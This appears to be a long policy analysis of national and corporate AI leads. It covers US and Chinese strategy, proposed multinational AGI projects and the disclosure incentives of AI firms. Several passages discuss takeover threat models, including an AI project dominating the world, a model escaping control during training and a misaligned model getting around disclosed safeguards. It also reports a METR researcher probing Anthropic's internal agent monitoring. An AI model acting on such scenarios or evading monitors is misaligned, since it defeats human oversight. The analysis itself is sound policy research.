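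The Action Plan's policy on open-weight models fits this account badly. It encourages American developers to release them, although Chinese developers can download them too. A state that valued denial above all else would try to stop such releases. The administration argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it wants those standards to rest on American values. So it is willing to give a rival some capability in exchange for influence over everyone else. It restricts chips, where the United States and its allies control much of the supply, and competes for users with models, where China offers open alternatives.

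### Safety for whom?

A security state has selfish reasons to care about safety, since it doesn't want weapons that fire at the wrong target. The Action Plan says that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes research into how models work and how to control them. It also calls for the government to test whether leading models can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, partly because American models show what adversaries will have later.

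The Biden White House had also planned to limit the government's own use of AI. Its memorandum ordered a framework that would prohibit some uses and require risk assessments, testing and human oversight for "high impact" ones. Agencies would list the high-impact uses every year. The framework would still allow waivers for critical missions.

Hegseth writes in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers intend. If that is what he means, he accepts less trustworthy systems in order to move faster. But he does not define the word, and he might mean agreement among the Pentagon's offices. Either way, the surrounding orders suggest a high tolerance for risk. He lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any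 requirement not set by statute.

Readers disagree about whether NSPM-11 continued in this direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift from cautious governance to "speed of adoption first". But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which technology firms were relatively unconstrained. His assessment also covers an executive order that Trump signed three days before NSPM-11. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), that order set up a voluntary scheme for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities.

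The two readings are compatible because companies now face more attention from the government than in 2025, while the government itself faces fewer limits. NSPM-11 requires that officials be able to monitor an AI system, correct it and make it pursue the objectives they set, which is safety in the sense of obedience to its user. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. But such surveillance was already illegal, which lends some support to the complaint in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to civil liberties.

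None of the documents from the two administrations names a level of danger at which the government would stop seeking more powerful AI. Even Biden's documents dealt with tests, safeguards and particular uses instead. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such thresholds for a state project, and a board that could block it from training the next model. She also wants technical staff to report dangerous abilities well before a model reaches a threshold, because AI progress is hard to predict and a model could escape control even during training.

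### China offers to share

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025), by contrast, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and says the world can realise its potential safely "only through global solidarity". The version published by the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf ties these aims to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reports that Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation.

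China continued this approach on 17 July 2026, when its main planning agency and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan covers eight areas, including better access to computing power, more high-quality data and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The Chinese plans are diplomatic documents, launched at an international conference and addressed largely to other governments, whereas Hegseth was writing to his own commanders. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that China wants to share while America wants to dominate. A fairer comparison would use what Beijing tells its own officials. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI, for example, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for closer integration of military and civilian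 work.

Sharing may also improve China's position relative to the United States. Chinese models trail American ones, and export controls restrict China's access to chips. Open models and a norm that everyone should have access to computing power help a country in that position, because they make it harder for the leader to keep its lead. ANSI also reads the 2025 plan as a sign that China wants to shape global rules during a technological contest.

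China's offer may still be sincere, and poorer countries could benefit from it whatever the motive. But a country that was behind would make the same offer out of either generosity or self-interest, so the test of China's motive would be whether it still favoured open access after taking the lead.

American officials have little doubt about China's aims. The commission claims that China seeks "global dominance" in key sectors, including AI. This is a rival's judgement, so it is weak evidence of what China wants, but it helps explain American policy. A government that expects its rival to use a lead to dominate will put a high value on denying it that lead.

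### How far the documents predict conduct

A strategy written for publication has to please several audiences. The Action Plan had to reassure companies that wanted fewer rules, allies that wanted chips and voters who worried about their jobs. Hegseth's memorandum had the narrower purpose of setting deadlines for particular officials, which makes it a better guide to what the department will try to do. The commission cannot give orders, so its report mostly shows which ideas had support in Washington.

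The most sensitive plans are missing from the public record. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that covered, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI. Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex on special initiatives, and NSPM-11 ordered another within 90 days. The published texts therefore probably understate secret use and action against rivals, and an empty cell in the table does not prove that a government has no such plans.

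The Trump administration promised to push AI into the armed forces and has issued orders to do so. The Action Plan called for aggressive adoption in July 2025, and less than six months later Hegseth cited it when he ordered the seven projects, the 30-day target and the board for removing obstacles. The results are harder to judge, but the June 2026 order to close the gap with public models implies that the government still lagged five months into the campaign.

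Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum containing Biden's safeguards, and its associated guidance after 19 months. The memorandum had required seven departments and offices to report on their work under it within 270 days and then every year for at least five years, but only the first of those reports had fallen due. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the decision by claiming that the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

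Some of Biden's safety policy survived. The government still tests frontier models with their developers' consent, now through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Testing also helps the government anticipate what rivals may soon be able to do, so it is useful to a president who cares mainly about the US lead, whereas the rules that limited the government's own use of AI served only safety.

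This evidence suggests that an American government with a large lead in AI would be more likely to try to keep it, use it militarily and withhold key inputs from rivals than to observe a previous president's limits on its use. But the evidence covers only two presidents of one country, and a later president could restore those limits.

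## What a coalition would want from a lead

A coalition pursues whatever its members agreed on, and each member joined because it expected to do better inside than outside. A company's investors want a return and a security state wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but a coalition has no such aim of its own.

Suppose a leading state could build a system worth 100 units by itself, its allies could build one worth 10, and a joint project would be worth 130. The leading state won't accept less than 100 or the allies less than 10, so they are bargaining over the remaining 20, and the allies will get between 10 and 30. Now suppose the allies can refuse to sell the leading state the machines that make its chips, which would cut the value of its solo project to 80. The joint project is still worth 130, but the allies can now demand up to 50. How much a member can demand therefore depends on how much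 the others would lose if it stayed out.

### What the leading state wants

In most proposals, the leading state is the United States, and one thing it could want from allies is money. Belfield expects the computing clusters for frontier AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, and allies could share the debt. This is a weak reason for a coalition at present, because American companies are already paying. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of five of them at over $700 billion in 2026.

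Chips give the United States a better reason to work with a coalition. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, Japanese and South Korean companies supply other parts of the process, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. A coalition could agree to supply the United States first and not to supply its rivals.

Allies also have talented researchers, who might hesitate to build a system that would leave their own countries at America's mercy. A joint project would also look more legitimate. Belfield argues that it would make an adversary less afraid of a surprise attack, since Washington would have to persuade its allies and several companies to take part.

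### What the other members want

The other members would mostly be middle powers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as places that have no frontier developer but can influence how others deploy AI, for example through the size of their market. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that everyone else has to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI, which they could lose access to or have to accept on worse terms, and avoiding it, which could leave them behind economically and militarily.

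These countries want access to the best systems, which a long-term contract could give them. They also want a say in how those systems are used and protection from whoever controls them, and for that they need a coalition.

In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya, signed a call for control of frontier AI. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they asked for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluators and perhaps a new United Nations institution to set standards. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The leaders wanted influence over other people's systems rather than a share in owning one. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon called for like-minded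 countries to build AI together as well as govern it.

Belfield thinks a coalition would have to offer companies the profits they would want, because buying the leading developers at market price would cost trillions and seizing them would provoke a legal and political fight.

### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. The laboratory would first try to make models of existing ability provably safe, and would stop if it failed. The consortium's members would share discoveries such as new medicines.

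Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project, order the next generation of chips in advance and train a model for its members. If this went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Private developers could then join it or work with older chips.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, goes into the most detail. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later members, including companies, could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that obey certain rules.

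| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Any country | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Nine founders, then other countries and companies |
| Who decides | Left open | The American government, after consulting the others | The United States on most matters, but not on major ones |
| Other frontier projects | Illegal | Short of the best chips | Members need the project's permission |
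| Treatment of outsiders | Export controls on AI chips | No frontier chips for adversaries, but some evidence of peaceful intent | Benefits or exclusion from AI trade, depending on their conduct |

The leading state would have to give up the most under MAGIC, closing its own frontier projects in return for greater safety and a share of the discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. MacAskill, by contrast, gives the United States a majority and half the data centres because he thinks it would otherwise refuse.

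His list of founders leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. This is one weakness of the list, because the other founders would have more leverage over the United States if the most important chip maker were on their side.

### Coalitions without the United States

Belfield thinks that if Washington insisted on going alone, its allies could threaten to start their own joint project, although he considers this very much a second-best option. Others make such a project their first choice. Public AI (2025) promotes an "Airbus for AI", a multilateral laboratory "for the rest of the world", named after the aircraft maker that several European countries created together.

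Abecassis and colleagues believe that middle powers could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, but would probably need much more investment to keep up after that. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it includes people who have moved away, such as a Canadian who has settled in California. They argue that an inspiring and well-funded project could persuade such people to return.

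In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a joint frontier AI project by middle powers. Governments would have to fund it, because these countries' capital markets are too shallow. Leicht is a sceptic who has begun to take the idea more seriously, and he invites readers to treat the sketch either as a plan or as proof that the project would never work.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg made a much smaller start on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, they plan a non-profit laboratory with over €1 billion in resources, including €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help from companies over five years. The governments are also considering 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running non-stop, compared with the 100,000 chips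 Belfield estimated for a cluster of GPT-5's generation.

The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science rather than try to match the leading chatbots. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The founders want open science, but they also want start-ups to make money from the results. They have not yet decided how to license the laboratory's models, so it is unclear whether this coalition would share a breakthrough or sell it.

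A larger group of nineteen EU countries has signed up to a joint programme of industrial AI across sectors from farming to defence, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*. Spreading the work instead of building a single flagship model lets many members benefit, but it also makes a lead at the frontier less likely.

### The world-government argument

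Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a different reason to want a multilateral project. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Whoever governs the first project to build AGI will control what its AGI does.
2. AGI may quickly lead to superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human.
3. A project with superintelligence could dominate everyone else and become a world government in all but name.
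4. Such a government is less likely to become a dictatorship if several states control it.
5. It is therefore more desirable for the first project to be multilateral.

The governing board would control the AI by choosing the principles it follows and settling unclear cases. Forethought assumes that alignment works. If it doesn't, nobody controls the system. A company that trained the system under contract might also have more control in practice than the governments that hired it.

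Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast AI would improve, how long the improvement would last or how few hands it would be in. It claims only that we can't rule out the extreme case. It also says that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up. Leads have been short so far, which fits that possibility, but this is weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do AI research by itself.

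Forethought describes a scenario, which it calls speculative, where a project achieves domination by automating 99% of the economy, quickly building an army and disarming other powers without bloodshed. Other states could demand a copy of the system before it was too late, by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. The project could also choose to give power back.

The case for having several governments hold the lead is that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A company's board has no experience of governing political power. Forethought also expects the state to take over a private project anyway, hastily and without allies.

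But Forethought also concedes that a coalition is more likely than a single state to become a world government. It would have more military power, it could include the whole chip supply chain, and fewer strong countries would be left to resist it. So a coalition makes a takeover more likely even if it makes one less dangerous:

*chance of dictatorship = chance that the project dominates the world × chance that a dominant project becomes a dictatorship*

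Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single state's project has a 20% chance of dominating the world and a 50% chance of becoming a dictatorship if it does. The overall risk of a dominant dictatorship is then 10%. If a coalition has a 30% chance of dominating but only a 20% chance of then becoming a dictatorship, the risk falls to 6%. But if its members restrain each other badly and the chance of dictatorship after domination is 40%, the risk is 12%, which is higher than for the single state. The argument for a coalition therefore depends on its members being able to stop one another.

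Forethought holds its conclusions weakly. It claims that the prospect of world government makes a multilateral project more desirable, not that such a project is best overall. MacAskill tentatively favours one, but worries that it might make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. That is a reasonable way to count the diversity of views, but it doesn't answer the objection that the billions of people left out would live under a world government they never chose.

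Forethought adds that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31%.

### Members and outsiders

A coalition of democracies could share generously among its members and treat everyone else as a security state would. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a share of its profits and a promise that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

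These terms might appeal to a country with no frontier AI, but China would have to give up its own. Countries in good standing would receive 10% of the shares, half divided equally among them and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get about 0.9% of the shares if every country qualified. It could buy more by joining, but the United States would still have a majority.

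Actual groupings can include both democracies and other states. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). None of those three is a liberal democracy, but a supply-chain pact needs energy and logistics as well as shared values. The signatories do not jointly own an AI system. Still, a security coalition may choose its members for their usefulness rather than their form of government, and if it does, there is little reason to expect democratic restraint from it.

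Countries outside the coalition also have an alternative to joining it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July to found China's World AI Cooperation Organisation.

A coalition would be less hostile to outsiders if it included countries with ties to them. The founding members in MacAskill's proposal are all close security partners of the United States. A country with ties to both the United States and China, such as Brazil, would have more reason to oppose cutting China off. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could not by itself strip a country of its good standing, so members like Brazil could influence that decision. MAGIC would go further by inviting China from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could conflict with security,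 and suggest that many countries join the ban on other projects while only a few take part in the most sensitive research.

Promises would help only if outsiders could rely on them. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could break a promise to respect its neighbours' sovereignty, and nobody could punish it. Outsiders would have more reason to trust promises that took effect before it gained that advantage, such as shares handed over in advance or inspections of the data centres. Belfield suggests showing adversaries edited versions of the project's risk assessments and test results. That could reassure them about a particular training run, but not about what the members would do with the finished system.

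### Feasibility, speed and security

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises two problems for a global project. The project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any one of them. MacAskill would address the first problem by asking little of the United States, which would still control most decisions. But the other members would have less protection if the United States kept more control.

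MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding chip-making equipment or supplying China instead. He admits that many of these look unlikely today, but argues that governments would act differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. American leaders would also accept greater sacrifices if they expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress driven by AI itself. He thinks they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity, in which case sharing costs would be a larger part of the appeal.

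If the project needed $1 trillion, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or an average of about $19 billion each. The seven European governments and their corporate partners have so far found little more than €1 billion in total.

A coalition might also be slow. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending. MacAskill would keep the founding group small, hire existing AI companies and fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but he accepts that in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to pause at dangerous moments. The plan depends on rivals stopping or falling far behind. If China did neither, the coalition would be in a race while still needing a two-thirds vote to deploy a model.

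Finally, more members mean more chances for spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, America's wartime atomic bomb programme. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security officials guard them.

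MacAskill is also worried about the United States itself. He would spread the data centres among the founders, give each founder's leaders a switch that could shut the centres down and, if technically possible, split the encrypted model among the founders. This would give thieves more sites to attack. Belfield's arrangement is easier to guard, but the allies would have to rely on the United States not to shut them out. The United States shut out Britain and Canada after they had contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project.

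## Why investors, customers and staff push AI firms to reveal progress

A firm that keeps its best AI system for its own use still has reasons to announce that the system exists, because it needs money from investors, orders from customers and work from researchers who could easily get jobs elsewhere. Each group wants different evidence of progress, and the firm can often provide it without telling rivals how to catch up.

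### Four things a firm can reveal

A firm can reveal that it is ahead, what its system can do, how it built the system, or the system itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it published test scores and let customers use the model. But it hid the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

| What the firm reveals | Who wants it most | How the firm shows it | Main risk to the firm |
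|---|---|---|---|
| That it is ahead | Investors and recruits | Rankings, sales, announcements | Rivals speed up |
| What the system can do | Customers and investors | Test results, finished work | Rivals learn what is possible |
| How it built the system | Researchers | Papers and talks | Rivals copy the method |
| The system itself | Customers | Trials and subscriptions | Copying from outputs, misuse |

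### Investors

AI companies order computing power years before they earn the revenue to pay for it. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, a year's revenue would not quite cover the commitments due within 12 months, let alone salaries, and covering the full $895.4 billion would take about 13 years. Unless sales grow several times over, the company will have to keep raising money from investors.

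Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion privately. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

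OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had moved its listing to 2027. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, and it cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion by then, and its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

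To justify such valuations, a firm has to persuade investors that its next models will sell too. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The need to persuade investors gives a firm a reason to advertise even its internal use of AI. PitchBook's analyst note *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, for example, treats the fact that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's production code as strong validation of the product. But investors don't want a firm to publish its methods, because rivals could copy them and the shares would lose value.

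The pressure also depends on how much cash the firm has. The share sales would raise Anthropic's reserves from about $132 billion to about $237 billion, over three times what falls due within a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure. The money makes that promise easier to keep for now, but it covers only about a quarter of the company's commitments. OpenAI has not finished its funding round, so it has more need to impress investors soon.

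### What a listed company must disclose

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its business, finances and main risks. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One was that AI systems used to help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Investors can learn from such warnings what might go wrong, but a rival would learn very little about how to build Claude.

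Even this information reached the public late. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June but did not publish the statement until 26 October.

Once listed, a company must report its results every quarter and promptly disclose certain events, such as a serious cyberattack, but it has no general duty to announce everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, whereas a half-truth can. A listed firm could therefore stay silent about an unreleased model. But investors could sue if it told them its progress had slowed while that model was improving quickly.

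A stock market listing also makes it harder for a firm to raise money on the strength of secret progress. OpenAI, which is still private, can show an unreleased model to a few chosen investors. If Anthropic, which is now listed, gives some investors information that would matter to its share price, it has to tell the whole market, unless those investors agree to keep the information confidential.

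### Customers

Suppose three firms have AI systems worth $90, $60 and $30 a month to a customer who can't tell them apart. She will pay the average, $60, for any of them. The best firm can charge more if it publishes honest test results. Once it does, she will pay only $45, the average of the other two, for either of the remaining systems. The second firm then publishes too, because its system is worth $60, and the customer concludes that the last firm has the worst system.

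The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It assumes that firms report their results honestly and can publish them easily, and that customers know every firm has some. The last assumption fails for a system that a firm uses only in-house, because customers don't know the system exists and so can't hold the firm's silence against it. Customers therefore put much less pressure on a firm to disclose its internal systems than to be open about the products it sells. The exception is a customer choosing a supplier for several years, who will want some assurance about future models.

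Benchmark results are the easiest way for a firm to show its model's quality. They make models simple to compare, but a firm can choose which results to report and can tune its model to the tests.

*System cards* are documents that developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, its failures and the safety tests they ran. Because a card includes bad results, it is more believable than an advertisement. It also helps a bank or hospital that has to justify its choice of supplier.

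*Trial access* is the best proof of what a model can do, because customers can test it on their own work, though rivals can sign up too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic, in its filing, calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude often persuade their employers to buy it.

Customers also want to use the abilities a firm advertises. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints that they refused legitimate requests. It claimed that the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The update shows that customers' complaints can influence how much of a system a firm makes available. It doesn't prove that Anthropic accepted more danger,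 because the new safeguards may just make fewer mistakes.

### Staff

Researchers want to publish because papers show their peers and other employers what they can do. A firm that stops them from publishing has to offer something else, such as higher pay or more computing power for their experiments.

Staff who own shares have another reason to want progress made public, since the news may raise the share price. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks. If Anthropic had a secret breakthrough, it would probably have to stop the employees who knew of it from selling shares, so they would want the company to announce it.

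But a firm can also use shares to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and dropped the terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about dangers. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. Such whistleblowers mostly want to reveal risks and broken promises, but they may have to disclose what a system can do to explain the danger.

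Employees who change jobs take with them what they know about how a system works. In July 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. An employer there can forbid its researchers to take files or trade secrets, but the researchers will still remember which experiments failed.

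Leaks usually reveal less. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, partly because of its results in mathematics. Reuters later reported that the project had become "Strawberry", which OpenAI released as o1-preview ten months after the first leak. Outsiders learned that OpenAI might be ahead but spent those months guessing how the system worked.

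### Reasons to keep quiet

Even a bare announcement can help rivals, because they learn from it which of many possible research directions is worth funding. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, even though OpenAI had hidden that model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so we can't tell how much time the announcement saved it. A firm that sells access to its system gives away more, because rivals can also train their own models on the system's outputs (distillation).

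*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses what a firm might give away by describing the models it uses in-house. If it disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. A description of its safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, get around them. If the firm revealed that its models work for long periods with little supervision, regulators might take an interest.

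Most of these risks give a firm more reason to hide its methods than its results. Investors and customers don't need the methods, so only researchers push hard to publish them.

Google DeepMind's conduct tests how much that push matters. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they could not imagine it publishing the transformer paper today. That paper, published by Google researchers in 2017, described the design that OpenAI and others used to build their language models.

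Although Google had become more secretive, in November 2026 its Gemini 4 Carbon was within five points of the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index. This suggests that researchers' wish to publish is not decisive, since otherwise we would expect Google to have lost so many of them that it fell behind or became more open again. But this is weak evidence, because Google can pay people very well and its main competitors had also become more secretive, so an unhappy researcher had few better places to go.

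Safe Superintelligence is a test of how strongly investors and customers push AI firms to reveal progress. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without publishing any benchmark results, it raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

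So investors will fund a secret project if they trust its founders. But Sutskever had earned much of that trust through published research, which a new laboratory run by unknown people could not match. Anthropic raised about 36 times as much in one month as Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by then. $3 billion is enough to do research in secret, but not to build data centres on Anthropic's scale. Sutskever also became less sure of the plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence might release something earlier, partly because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

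### From internal use to announcement

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in March 2023, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. He adds that developers also used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release, although the companies did not say for how long. OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra for weeks, and Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

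These gaps don't prove that the companies were hiding anything, because a developer needs time to test a model and its own employees are convenient testers. We also can't tell whether the gaps are getting shorter, because companies choose which ones to report and may count from different stages of training. Any model that a company never mentioned would be missing from the record.

A firm can also announce a model long before it releases it, or even if it never does. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In September, OpenAI had credited the same model with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The manuscripts included work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution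 of prime numbers, and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can therefore confirm those results without using the model or trusting OpenAI. They have to check the other arguments themselves, and OpenAI warned that those could contain errors. A correct proof is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because the model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But the proofs don't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much computing power it needed.

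OpenAI thus revealed its lead in mathematics and what its model could do, but withheld the model and the details of how it was built. This suited investors and researchers. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at the time and wanted to finish before Anthropic's listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. It could also have published simply because the results were useful to mathematicians, or because its staff wanted the credit.

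### What regulators learn about internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* predicted in 2025 that companies might cut back on external releases as they competed to automate AI research. By late 2026 this had not generally happened, since the leading companies still sold most of what they announced.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains why internal deployment should concern regulators. For in-house work, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs. Companies can also alter an internal model continuously, so a safety assessment may soon be out of date. The paper compares how California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules treat internally deployed models.

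| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" are undefined | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Apparently, with an exception for scientific research |
| What must developers report? | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | A detailed report when a model goes on the market, but only a general safety framework for internal systems |
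| When must they report incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life |

New York's column describes the act as the governor signed it in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state finalised it the following spring and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also requires developers to register, so its officials know whom to ask. California does not require registration, but it protects certain employees who report dangers, which New York's act as signed did not. Both states receive confidential summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent check. Rivals and the public therefore learn little from these reports, and officials mostly have to trust what developers tell them.

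Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use, which seems to include a company that gives a model to its staff. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses a model only to help design the next one could call this research, although it is also the core of a commercial business. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reads the exemption narrowly. If courts read it broadly, regulators might not hear about the internal use that most extends a company's lead.

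Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models compare with their public ones, how long the models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and auditors would get the details in confidence. Developers would report test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

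This would tell officials about a hidden lead without helping rivals close it. Some outside scrutiny of this kind already happens. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Neither American law requires such an inspection, so he needed Anthropic's permission.

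## When states and coalitions keep a technological lead secret

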